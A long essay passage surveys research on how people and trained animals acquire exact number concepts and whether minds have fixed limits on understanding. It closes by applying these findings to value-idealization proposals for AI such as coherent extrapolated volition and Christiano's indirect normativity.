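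Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing *possessed* concepts from *manifest* ones. A person possesses a concept if she could come to use it, and it is manifest if she can use it now. On Rey's view, bootstrapping can make a possessed concept manifest but never creates a concept. Carey answers that by this definition everyone possesses "seven", "quark" and "democracy" at birth, simply because some process of development ends in these concepts. Nobody would deny that, so it doesn't explain how people learn.

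Carey is right that the definition leaves the psychology open, but the distinction between possessing a concept and manifesting it fits the two kinds of conceptual limit. In Rey's terms, a person who lacks a tool possesses the concept but cannot manifest it, while a person with a fixed limit does not possess it at all. Carey and Rey agree that people can get from three to seven, but disagree about whether they already had the concept of seven in some form.

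### Two children who count differently after nine

A separate objection is that Carey's fourth step does not lead to the natural numbers. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan. Both can recite the number words up to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and infer that the next word always means one more.

A "diabolic parent" then teaches Jan an unusual way to continue. Fran calls ten cookies "ten" and eleven "eleven". Jan's number words start over after nine, like the hours on a clock, so she calls ten cookies "none" and both eleven and twenty-one "one". She moves to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie, so she follows the rule as strictly as Fran does. But her system has only ten numbers, each of which comes after another, while the natural numbers never run out and the first one doesn't come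 after any other.

Rips and colleagues answer the objection that no real parent does this by arguing that Fran succeeds only because she also learns how the English number words continue. In their view, the structure of the word list then explains what Carey attributes to the induction. They also deny that the twins face the ordinary problem of choosing between theories that fit the same data, because at this stage the twins know neither of the two ways to continue.

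Children also learn lists that repeat, such as the days of the week, so their experience does not obviously steer them away from Jan's system. In a later paper, *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) suggest that children instead build general schemas for mathematics from the top down. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, calls this a false contrast, arguing that some of the proposals they reject are worked-out versions of the one they favour.

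The objection is strong against the claim that the induction gives children an endless series of numbers, but much weaker against the claim that it gives them a number such as seven. Jan's rule picks out exactly seven cookies until someone teaches her to start over. A person can have exact numbers up to the end of a finite list without knowing how to continue it. The Awetý number words, for example, end at twenty, and Awetý speakers use them accurately. The induction could therefore supply the concept that people without numerals seem to lack, even if an understanding of infinity has to come from somewhere else.

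### A learner that builds a counting program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman wrote a computer model to test whether simple abilities are enough to produce the rule. The model hears number words together with sets of objects, for instance "two cats" in a scene with two cats, a horse and three dogs. It tries to find a short program that turns a set into the right word. It can use only a few basic operations, such as these:

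- check whether a set has exactly one, two or three items
- take an item out of a set
- move to the next word in the memorized list
- choose between two actions, depending on whether something is true
- run the whole program again on another set, which programmers call recursion

The model has no operation that adds one to a number, but it can combine its existing operations into a program that counts. If a set has one item, the program returns "one". Otherwise, it takes an item out, runs again on the rest, and returns the number word after the result. Given four fish, the program removes one at a time until a single fish is left, which it labels "one". It then moves forward one word for each fish it removed and arrives at "four".

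The model chooses among programs with Bayes' rule, where *L* is a program and *D* is everything it has heard:

P(*L* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *L*) × P(*L*)

P(*L*) is higher for shorter programs and lower for programs that use recursion. P(*D* | *L*) is higher for programs that predict the words people use. In Piantadosi and colleagues' main example, which has a list of ten words, a program that gives the right word for a set assigns that word a probability of 0.775. A program that gives no answer assigns the right word 0.1, and a program that gives a wrong answer assigns it 0.025. Leaving "four" undefined, much as a three-knower does, therefore scores better than giving it a wrong meaning.

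These numbers also explain the sudden leap. The counting program is slightly shorter than a program that handles only "one", "two" and "three", but the penalty for recursion makes it about e²⁵ times less likely at the start. Both programs explain the first three words equally well. Each number word above "three" in the model's input raises the probability of the counting program relative to the other by a factor of about 3.6 on average, allowing for some mistaken words, so it takes about 20 such words to offset the penalty. Adults use these larger number words less often with young children, so the evidence builds slowly. Once the counting program becomes the more likely of the two, the model has the meaning of every word on the list at once.

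The model provides a partial answer to the objection from Rips and colleagues. It can represent a counting system that starts over, as Jan's does, and it learns such a system if the number words in its input follow that pattern. Otherwise it learns ordinary counting, because that program is simpler. Which program is simpler depends on the operations that Piantadosi and colleagues gave the model, and they acknowledge that its predictions would change if young children turned out to find remainders easy to compute. The model also starts with a memorized list of number words, so it does not explain how children learn to continue the list beyond the words they know.

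Fodor was partly right about a learner of this kind. The model can only combine operations it already has, so in Rey's sense it possesses the counting program from the start. But "seven" does not have to be innate as a separate concept, because the model can build its meaning from those operations. The program is still new in the sense that the model cannot use it until it has worked out how to combine them.

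A teacher gives this kind of learner the word list and enough examples, and the learner finds the right combination of operations. She would face a fixed limit if she lacked a necessary operation, or if the shortest adequate program were too long for her to find or run. The model shows that one set of simple operations is enough for counting. It cannot show that children have those operations or search among programs this way, and Piantadosi and colleagues do not claim that children search as the computer does.

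Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, looked for signs of such combinations in adults. They measured how often the numbers from 1 to 99 appear in books in six languages, and predicted the frequencies from how complex it is to build each number out of ones by addition and multiplication. As they expected, 24 is more common than 26, and 36 is more common than 34. However, 24 and 36 may be common partly because people often use multiples of twelve for hours, months and dozens. Small effects of divisibility by two and three remained when they excluded multiples of five and twelve.

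The model explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency. A simple rule that larger numbers are rarer explained 82%, so most of the model's success does not depend on multiplication. The model also did not capture the especially high frequency of multiples of ten. Adults who have learned arithmetic may think of 24 as a product without having acquired the concept that way as children. The study supports the idea that people combine number concepts, but it provides little evidence about how children first acquire the concept of five.

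### How much of number is innate

Laurence and Margolis (2007), in *Linguistic Determinism and the Innate Basis of Number*, distinguish three positions. Empiricists hold that people learn about number with general abilities alone. Weak nativists accept innate abilities such as the approximate number system, but hold that people have to learn every exact number. Strong nativists hold that at least some exact numbers are innate.

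In 1978, the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued that children are born with an ordered series of mental symbols, which they called numerons, and that learning to count means matching the words of a language to this series. They and Alan Leslie later proposed that a version of Peano's successor function is innate.

Wynn's results are hard to reconcile with this view. If children already have an inner counting list, it is unclear why they need a year or so to match "one, two, three" to it after learning to recite the words. Gelman replied that Give-N underestimates what children know. The pointing test that Silver and colleagues used demands less of children and did reveal some extra knowledge, but only of the next word or two. People without numerals also seem unable to use inner symbols to remember seven hidden objects. A strong nativist can still say that people have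 the symbols but need words to access them. In that case, the innate list explains little about what people can do.

Laurence and Margolis defend a more modest version, an innate number module with detectors for one, two, three and perhaps four items. The module need not contain knowledge of arithmetic, or even of the order of these numbers. They argue that weak nativists have never explained in enough detail how exact numbers could arise from estimates and from attention to a few objects. They quote the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who compared the idea to asking a black-and-white television to learn about colours.

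The evidence for such a module in infants is ambiguous. Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a curtain, and visibly added a second doll. When the curtain fell, the infants looked longer if they saw one doll or three than if they saw two. They may have represented the number two, or kept track of two separate dolls and noticed that one was missing or extra.

The modest version is close to the computer model, which starts with tests for exactly one, two and three items. In both, the child has to build the larger numbers. Even if Laurence and Margolis are right about the first few numbers, a person without numerals still has to acquire the concept of seven.

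Spelke proposes that children form the concept of exact number by using everyday words and grammar, rather than counting, to combine their two innate abilities. This would explain why Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that some Tsimane' children understood exact equality before they had mastered counting. But evidence from homesigners makes it unlikely that a shared language is necessary for every part of the concept.

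Núñez and others regard exact number as a product of culture. Sarnecka, in *Learning to Represent Exact Numbers*, likewise describes exact numbers as a structure that people invented and children acquire gradually. This view is compatible with Carey's account, which Sarnecka adopts, because a society can invent the list of number words and the practice of counting while each child still has to work out what they mean. The variety of counting systems and the wide range of ages at which children learn to count both support the cultural view. But culture alone cannot explain how people learn exact number, because they also need minds that can use what their culture invented.

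### Counting without knowing that every number has a next one

Many full counters do not know that adding one object to a set of seven makes eight, which they should know if they had become full counters by discovering that the next word means one more. *Procedures and principles of number* reports that some Tsimane' full counters had a poor grasp of this principle, as many children in industrialized countries do. The researchers conclude that people learn number piece by piece, as a set of procedures, and do not infer the general principles all at once.

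O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians*, found more surprising gaps among adults in a remote Tsimane' village where most goods cost a multiple of five bolivianos. Of 18 adults with little or no schooling, 11 worked out prices when they sold produce. Ten of these sellers correctly added 10 and 5 as prices. Among all 18, more people could add these prices than could add one object and two objects.

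The researchers then asked everyone to add one or five to twelve different numbers, without mentioning prices. The sellers were right more often when the starting number was a multiple of five:

| Sellers' correct answers | Starting number a multiple of five | Other starting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one | 75% | 62% |
| Adding five | 73% | 53% |

One seller, whom the paper calls ML, could hand over any number of objects up to eight but answered none of the 24 sums correctly. The researchers suspected that he was thinking of prices, so they asked about stones. He said that one stone and another stone made five, and that two stones and one more made eight.

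ML may have misunderstood what the questions were for, and a single unusual case cannot settle how most people learn. The wider pattern among the sellers is harder to dismiss. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that it is evidence against any theory on which people derive all larger numbers by repeatedly adding one, whether the rule is innate or learned. That goes a little too far, because a person could use such a rule to count objects in front of her without being able to apply it to a spoken sum. The counting program in the computer model is limited in the same way. It turns a set into a word but cannot be used to work out what comes after seven. The results do show that someone can find the exact size of a set without having a general idea of number that she can use for other purposes.

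In a larger sample, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that 58% of the 96 unschooled adults were full counters, but none of the unschooled children, all aged eight or younger, were. If these adults developed as slowly as unschooled children do now, many of them learned to count in later childhood, adolescence or adulthood, perhaps through trade. Unlike the Pirahã, they had grown up with a language that has numerals.

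Some of them went well beyond counting. A seller of about 60, whom the paper calls GC, said he had taught himself numbers by matching his fingers to objects. He had never been to school, but he correctly answered 11 of the 12 questions about adding one.

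## Trained animals and the arguments for fixed limits on understanding

GC learned to count without a teacher. A few animals have had years of almost daily lessons with number symbols, and none has got as far as he did. These animals start with the same abilities as people who do not count: small-set tracking and the approximate number system. If they fail to learn exact number even after people teach them symbols for it, a lack of symbols cannot be their only difficulty. Several thinkers have gone further and argued that because other animals have limits on what they can understand, people must have fixed limits too.

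### Ai and the numerals from 0 to 9

In 1985 the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in *Use of numbers by a chimpanzee* that a five-year-old chimpanzee, Ai, could choose the right numeral for sets of one to six objects. She could also name the colour and kind of object in 300 types of display. She later learned the numerals up to 9, and then 0.

The trainers of the chimpanzee Ai introduced each numeral only after she had become proficient with the one before. *Numerical Competence in Non-Human Primates* (Krachun, 2002) describes how little of her learning carried over from one task to the next. Ai had learned with everyday objects such as toothbrushes, spoons and gloves. When her trainers replaced these with dots on a screen, she needed more than 150 sessions to learn to label the dots. She then needed separate training to do the reverse, choosing dots to match a numeral.

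The chimpanzee also did not know that the numerals came in an order, although she had learned them in that order. When Tomonaga, Matsuzawa and Itakura first tested her on this in *Teaching Ordinals to a Cardinal-Trained Chimpanzee* (1993), she touched the numerals almost at random. She learned to touch 1 before 2, but she needed a new lesson to touch 3 before 4 and another to touch 5 before 6. She did worse than chance on the new pair of 2 and 3, because her trainers had always rewarded her for touching 3 first. Once she had learned all 36 pairs of the numerals from 1 to 9, she could put three, four or five numerals in order.

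Ai's response times suggest that she was not counting. She took equally long to label one, two or three items, and longer for each further item, as people do. But she sped up at the largest number she had learned, which was at first seven, then eight, then nine. If she had been counting, nine dots should have taken her longer than eight. Krachun reports one possible explanation, which is that an animal estimating eight has to rule out both seven and nine, but at the largest number it knows, it has only one neighbour to rule out. Ai also still confused 0 with 1 after two decades of training.

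### Chimpanzees and the order of 1 to 19

Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, 2023) taught Ai and five other chimpanzees to touch the numerals up to 19 in ascending order. All six already knew the order of 1 to 9 and had practised each new neighbouring pair, from 9 and 10 up to 18 and 19. The training took three years and eight months. Ai and her son Ayumu came to the test booths on 630 days and usually did four to six sessions of 50 trials a day. Even at four sessions a day, that is about 126,000 trials each.

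At his best, the chimpanzee Ayumu touched the numerals 1 to 17 in the right order in a single trial. The four most successful chimpanzees were also tested on ordering four neighbouring numerals, a task that guessing would get right 4% of the time. They succeeded in about 92% of trials with numerals from 1 to 9 and just as often with numerals from 11 to 19, but in only 81% when 10 was included. The equal scores suggest that they ignored the left-hand "1" in the larger numerals and reused the order they already knew. A person who understands the decimal system can carry on to 20 and 30 in the same way, but Muramatsu and Matsuzawa leave open whether the chimpanzees could.

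Animals can also learn an order without any idea of quantity. Many species infer that if one group member dominates a second, and the second dominates a third, the first dominates the third. The chimpanzees may have treated the numerals as ranks of this kind. Apart from Ai, none of them had learned that "5" stands for five things.

### Sheba and Alex

Only two apes and one parrot have learned exact symbols for set sizes, according to Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. They are Ai; Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen trained in the United States; and Alex, Irene Pepperberg's own grey parrot, who answered questions aloud in English.

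| | Ai | Sheba | Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set labelled | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| How the symbols came | In numerical order, 0 last | In numerical order | 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 6 and 1, then 7 and 8 |
| Order of the symbols | Learned pair by pair | Learned with extra training | Inferred for 1 to 6 |
| Size of a new number inferred from its place | No | No | Yes, for 7 and 8 |

Sheba could add small numbers as well as match symbols to sets. In *Numerical Competence in a Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen and Berntson hid up to four pieces of food in two of three places, and she chose the numeral for the total. When they hid numerals instead of food, she added those too. She was above chance from the first sessions, although nobody had taught her to combine sets. But she and other chimpanzees had trouble with order. In *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*,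 Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1993) tested three animals on a new pair of numerals, 2 and 4, and only one reliably chose the larger. After more training, two of the three were right on the first trial with every new pair.

Alex learned to name plastic numerals from 1 to 6 using the words he already used for sets of objects. His trainers then showed him two numerals of different colours and asked which colour was bigger or smaller. He could answer without the hundreds of trials that nonhuman primates had needed to get this far, according to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*.

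Pepperberg and a colleague then tested whether he could work out what a numeral meant from its place in the order. They taught him to say "seven" and "eight" when he saw the numerals 7 and 8, without showing him sets of those sizes. This took almost a year. He learned in about two more months that 7 is more than 6 and 8 is more than 7. When they then showed him sets of seven and eight objects, he gave the right word on the first trials.

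Alex came closer than any ape to the leap that children make, but Pepperberg probably overstates what the result shows. Alex already knew which sets were six and had two spare number words for larger sets. He could have given the smaller number to the set that looked slightly larger than six, and the larger number to the other set. He would have had to tell seven objects from eight, but he would not have needed to know that each number is exactly one more than the last. A child who makes the leap also learns the meaning of every number word on her list, however long it is. Alex's list ended at eight, so his trainers could not see whether he would have gone on to nine and ten.

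The apes and the parrot, Alex, did not learn later symbols faster than earlier ones, whereas children don't need a separate lesson for each number above four. Pepperberg thinks Alex was slow because he had to learn to pronounce each word, and the speed of the later steps supports her explanation. The apes only had to touch or choose a symbol, so pronunciation cannot explain why they were slow.

### Monkeys with and without symbols

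Rhesus monkeys can apply a learned order to new quantities without any symbols. In an experiment that Krachun reviews, monkeys learned to put displays of one to four items in ascending order, and then correctly ordered pairs of displays with five to nine items. They could have done this by estimating the quantities.

Symbols seem to help monkeys. In a study that Pepperberg cites, monkeys that had learned symbols for quantities were much better than untrained monkeys at telling apart two large quantities that differed by one. Monkeys can therefore lack a tool much as people can, and gain some precision when they receive it. The title of *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Counting Ability and Can Count from One to Six* (2021) is a stronger claim. But a monkey that can count to six may have learned each number separately, as Ai did.

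### Telling a fixed limit from poor teaching

The animals may have had the wrong lessons. On Carey's account, children cannot make the leap without first memorising a list of number words. Pepperberg points out that Ai, Sheba and Alex learned what their symbols meant without first learning such a list. *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* describes an attempt to teach Alex to recite a list of altered Korean number words. But his trainers deliberately kept these words separate from the English ones he used for quantities, so the list could not help him with the English words.

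By contrast, five of the six chimpanzees in the later Kyoto study know a long list of numerals but have never learned what the numerals stand for, much like a three-year-old who can recite to ten. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa propose to teach them set sizes next. If the chimpanzees learned the sizes for 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then picked out five objects for "5" without being taught to, they would have made the same inference that children make. If they failed, the lack of a list could no longer explain the failure.

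Hauser and Carey (2003) argue that if an experiment gives animals extensive training, it should give people extensive training too. Ai has had far more teaching than any adult who grew up without numerals. The Pirahã adults taught in 1980, for example, had eight months of evening classes, so their failure and Ai's are not the same kind of evidence.

Correct answers can also mislead. Hauser and Spelke (2004), in *Evolutionary and developmental foundations of human knowledge*, warn that animals of different species, like children of different ages, can behave alike for different reasons. So researchers look for characteristic errors and limits, which reveal more about how an animal solves a task than its successes do. Ai's speed at the largest number is a similar clue to how she solved the task.

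If an animal had a fixed limit, its later symbols should take as much training as its early ones, and its skills should stay tied to the tasks it had practised. Ai's record fits both expectations. The failure should also persist when the teacher, the method and the learner's age all change, but three animals are too few to test this. Suppose that a teaching method works 30% of the time with learners who have no fixed limit. Five independent methods would then all fail about 17% of the time, so five failures would multiply the odds of a fixed limit relative to poor teaching by about six. But five versions of one method may share a flaw, in which case their failures provide little more evidence than a single failure.

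Alex, a parrot, inferred the order of numerals. Anyone who had studied only the apes might have concluded too early that no animal could. Pepperberg suspects that Alex did better because his training with symbols was much richer than theirs, including words for colours, shapes and materials and questions about what was the same or different. She also thinks that no training can give an animal a concept it lacks the basic capacity for. Nobody has given a chimpanzee quite the same training, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the species.

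### Problems, mysteries and the prime-number maze

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the questions science has not answered into problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which the human mind is not built to solve. He gives the example of a rat in a maze where the right path turns at every junction whose number is prime, such as the second, third, fifth and seventh. The rat might memorise a few turns, but it would never find the rule because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. People are animals too, so Chomsky infers that some rules must be beyond them in the same way. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that he considers it a "truism" that such limits exist for anyone who accepts modern biology.

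Many people would also fail the maze. Someone who estimated the number of junctions with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 would have a standard deviation of about 15 junctions by the ninety-seventh, and so could not tell whether to turn. An English speaker who had to repeat radio news aloud might soon lose count too. But the English speaker can stop repeating the news, and people without numerals can learn some. As far as anyone knows, no training would help the rat. An observer who saw only the wrong turns could not tell these cases apart.

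The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks people are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. Number can, since a few simple operations are enough to build a counting procedure. McGinn could therefore accept everything researchers have found about number and still be right about consciousness.

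McGinn's conjecture that human minds are closed to some things has little other support. To show that people are closed to something, he would need to know about the thing, about the human mind, and about why the two do not fit. People can say that rats are closed to prime numbers because people have that concept and can compare, but nobody can make that comparison for a concept that no person has.

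### Wolpert on what people cannot conceive

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert tries to get around this difficulty with indirect evidence. His starting point is that brains use a great deal of energy, so evolution should have given people little more intelligence than their ancestors needed. If a full account of reality requires some ability that was useless on the savanna, people probably lack it.

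Wolpert also argues statistically that people almost certainly lack some of the abilities needed to understand all of physical reality. He reasons that every other species that has ever lived lacks some of these abilities, since each lacks some part of human science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if *n* cases have all fit a pattern, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is almost 1 for a billion species.

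The limits of other species are a poor argument for limits on human understanding, though the conclusion may be true. None of the billion other species can prove that there is no largest prime, so by the same reasoning people almost certainly could not prove it either, although they have. People are not a random draw from the list of species, because they differ from all the others in exactly the abilities that the argument is about. The argument from energy has a similar weakness, because people know that 97 is prime even though no one on the savanna needed to know that, or needed the number at all.

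Wolpert's more interesting argument starts from the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. There may be equally basic ideas that people need in order to understand reality but cannot even imagine. This differs from not knowing how many cells a particular dinosaur had, because people know what it would be like to have that answer.

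Tools might not close such a gap. Wolpert grants that writing, mathematics and shared culture have greatly enlarged what people can do, but doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert argues that it would be a lucky coincidence if the form people use for conversation were also enough to describe everything there is.

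Exact number is a good test of the claim about tools, but Carey and Fodor would interpret the result differently, because only Carey thinks that number words add something new in kind. Either way, a person who has never encountered numerals can be unaware of what she would gain from them. Wolpert's suspicion that people may have such blind spots is therefore reasonable, but this doesn't establish whether any of them is permanent.

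### Extending a mind with tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues reply that such arguments confuse being unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners, but they cannot picture it as they can a cube. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments very precisely and still find the theory bewildering.

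Large numbers are an everyday example. Nobody can see at a glance that a heap has 97 beans rather than 96, but anyone who can count can find this out and knows exactly how the two numbers differ. People who count therefore represent 97 accurately with hardly any intuitive sense of it, and this rarely troubles them. If McGinn is predicting only that the true theory of consciousness will feel strange, that theory would be no worse off than much of modern physics.

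Boudry and colleagues also object that Chomsky and McGinn consider only a single brain without aids. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can build instruments that make it visible. No scientist could model the climate unaided, and probably no scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community as a whole does. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and concluding that human brains, which had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

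Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares something a mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to understanding it. They expect research to become gradually harder and think it unlikely to come to a sudden stop.

This argument puts the burden of proof only on those who claim that fixed limits exist. The fact that nobody can survey all future tools is equally a reason not to assume that they will suffice. Every aid in these examples also works by turning something into a form that people can already use. An ultraviolet camera helps because people can see pictures, and a numeral helps because they can learn a list and attach meanings to it. A tool extends only a mind that can use it. Ai had numerals for most of her life and could not do with them what a five-year-old child does.

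### Universal computers and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such a mismatch could arise for people. In the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls people universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. The argument draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing arrived at this idea in 1936 by analysing what a clerk does with pencil and paper, so a person who can follow simple written rules can in principle carry out any computation. On this view, a more powerful mind could only be faster or remember more, and people can make up for both with machines and notes.

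Deutsch compares this with the history of numerals. Tally marks become unwieldy as numbers grow, but ten digits whose value depends on their place can express any whole number. A modest change to a limited system can thus remove its upper limit. Boudry and colleagues use a similar analogy more cautiously, raising the possibility that other animals resemble an adding machine, with rigid limits, while people resemble a computer.

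The theory of computation gives far more support to the claim that people can carry out any program than to the claim that they can understand anything. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a person could follow written rules for replying to letters in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. The Tsimane' full counters who could not add one are a milder case of following a procedure without understanding it. Someone who understands a procedure can also predict roughly what it will produce, notice when a result must be wrong, and adapt the procedure to a new case.

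Even following the steps of a brain's computation would take a person too long. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 100 trillion. A clerk who recalculated one connection every second would need more than three million years to get through them all once. The brain does this many times within a single thought, so the clerk, who could in principle compute the thought, would die before learning what it was about.

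### Concepts too large to hold in mind

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between Deutsch's and Wolpert's. DragonGod argues that the human brain is a universal learner, and that the only concepts people cannot fully grasp are those too large for working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. Wolfram puts the adult limit at five to seven chunks. In DragonGod's view, pen and paper can make up for this limit, so a capable person with enough time and resources could grasp anything.

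Paper stores information, but the reader can take in only a little of it at a time. Suppose an idea has 20 parts and its meaning depends on how they all affect one another. There are 190 pairs among 20 parts and 1,140 groups of three. A person could write down and check every pair and group without ever understanding the whole idea.

People usually deal with this by grouping several parts into one unit. They think of 97, for example, as nine tens and seven, treating each ten as a single unit. People can manage an idea of any size if it breaks up this way at every level, because they never have to hold more than a few units in mind at once. The difficult ideas would be those that cannot be divided into small enough parts without losing the connections that matter, though a mind that could hold 50 units at once might find such ideas simple.

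Wolfram describes a related limit, which is that the only general way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step. But every such system also has some regularities that allow shortcuts, and Wolfram thinks of concepts as names for these. Human languages have about 30,000 common words. A larger brain might hold many more concepts and so see regularities where people see only a long calculation. People might still be able to check each of its predictions by running the steps, without the concept that made it easy.

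An idea might also take more than a lifetime to understand. A person reading 250 words a minute for ten hours a day would need 91 years to finish an explanation of five billion words. Several people could divide it among themselves, as scientists do, and act successfully on the result, though each would understand only a part. Boudry and colleagues count this as collective understanding, and it is enough for building a particle accelerator. It is less useful to a person who wants to know for herself whether the conclusion is right.

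Commenters on LessWrong raised further objections to DragonGod's view. One pointed out that nothing finite is a universal computer, because some programs are too big for it to run. Another asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If there is no sharp line, being able to learn anything is a matter of degree, and a mind could have more of this ability than the cleverest person. DragonGod could answer that slower learners only need more time, but a person who would need ten lifetimes to learn quantum mechanics cannot learn it in practice.

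A third commenter suggests that chimpanzees are universal learners too, and fail at mathematics only because they have short lives, small working memories and too few teachers. The Kyoto experiments make working memory an unlikely explanation by itself, because young chimpanzees can hold several numerals in mind and still not use them as children do. In one task, masks covered the other numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the smallest, so it had to remember where each one was. Ayumu sometimes did this as accurately as when the numerals stayed in view. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa describe the memory of young chimpanzees as extraordinary.

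### Which gap would separate people from a more capable mind

People's ability to work with exact numbers varies with the tools they have, but giving other animals such tools only partly closes the gap between them and people.

A mind more capable than any person's might have better tools, which people could learn to use, or it might be able to use tools that people cannot. Research on number cannot settle which is true, because it compares people only with each other and with species that lack full human language. Language may be the step that made people able to learn anything, as Deutsch believes. If so, people have already crossed the only important threshold, and chimpanzees are a poor guide to the human future. If there are more thresholds, people's success with number would not reveal them, because number is a concept people were able to reach.

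Ai's training suggests how to judge people's progress if they ever had such a teacher. If each new idea took as long to learn as the last, and people could use it only in the cases they had practised, they would be in Ai's position. If the lessons became quicker, and people began to work out the next idea before anyone explained it, they had only been missing a tool.

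## What the evidence implies for idealizing a person's values or beliefs

In an *idealization procedure*, someone works out what a person would want or believe with more knowledge, more time or better reasoning, and treats the result as a better guide than what the person says now. We do this informally when we stop a friend from boarding the wrong train because we know where she wants to go. The procedure requires an assumption about what the person could come to understand, so it matters whether the limits on their understanding are fixed or result from lacking a conceptual tool.

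### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed the method of idealizing a person's values to explain what it means for something to be good for that person. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by having the person call the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he considered a desire rational if it survived. In the 1980s Peter Railton instead imagined an adviser who is the same person with full information and flawless reasoning. On his account, what is good for the person is what this adviser would want her to want in her actual situation.

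For someone who cannot count, the two versions can give different results. An adviser who can count doesn't need a tally stick himself, but he may want the person he is advising to carry one because he knows that person cannot count.

AI researchers took up these theories because they need to say what a very capable machine should aim for. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend them as a basis for machine ethics because a machine with the wrong goals could become too powerful to stop. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", so the definition depends on which corrections count as suitable.

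### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a machine comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B. The machine would work out the volitions of all living people and act where they strongly agree. It would do so by imagining that people had changed in four ways:

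- They know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes.
- They think faster. Yudkowsky stretches this to include thinking better, even with extra neurons.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. A man who hates his own hatred would have less of it.
- They have grown up further together, since people form their views in company.

More knowledge and more contact with other people might give someone a missing tool, while extra neurons might get them past a fixed limit. Yudkowsky does not separate these cases. He measures *distance*, or how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard it explained. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

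Yudkowsky then recasts Fred as a hunter-gatherer from an invented group of islands and wonders how Fred would program a safe superintelligence. Fred would need years of education and new skills, and might have to become smarter. His possible future selves would probably write different programs, and he might not recognise himself in any of them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

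Yudkowsky wants the machine to treat distant wishes mainly as a reason for restraint. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can follow today. The machine should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably keep people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the wishes become too contradictory or unpredictable, it should stop and call a programmer.

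### Long deliberation, alone or in a team

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify such a procedure exactly. He believed the result was the first precise machine goal that was not obviously terrible, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. As he summarised it in *formalizing value extrapolation*, the procedure takes an emulation of a human mind, puts it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts whatever values the emulation eventually decides on.

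One commenter compared this to kidnapping someone and keeping him in a box until he answered a moral question, and said he might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by making the place pleasant and creating a community to work with. Another commenter thought it would be far too hard for one person to build that community while keeping everyone's values from drifting.

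A third asked whether the person would need some minimum level of intelligence. The commenters did not mention a narrower problem, that the person might not have numerals. In Christiano's version, the person works by running computer programs, and the process ends by producing a number for the machine to control. A brilliant adult who had grown up without numerals could not do either of these things at first, even with the environment's unlimited computing power.

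Christiano later became less ambitious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he had once thought an AI system must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term, and gave this as an example of how his views had changed.

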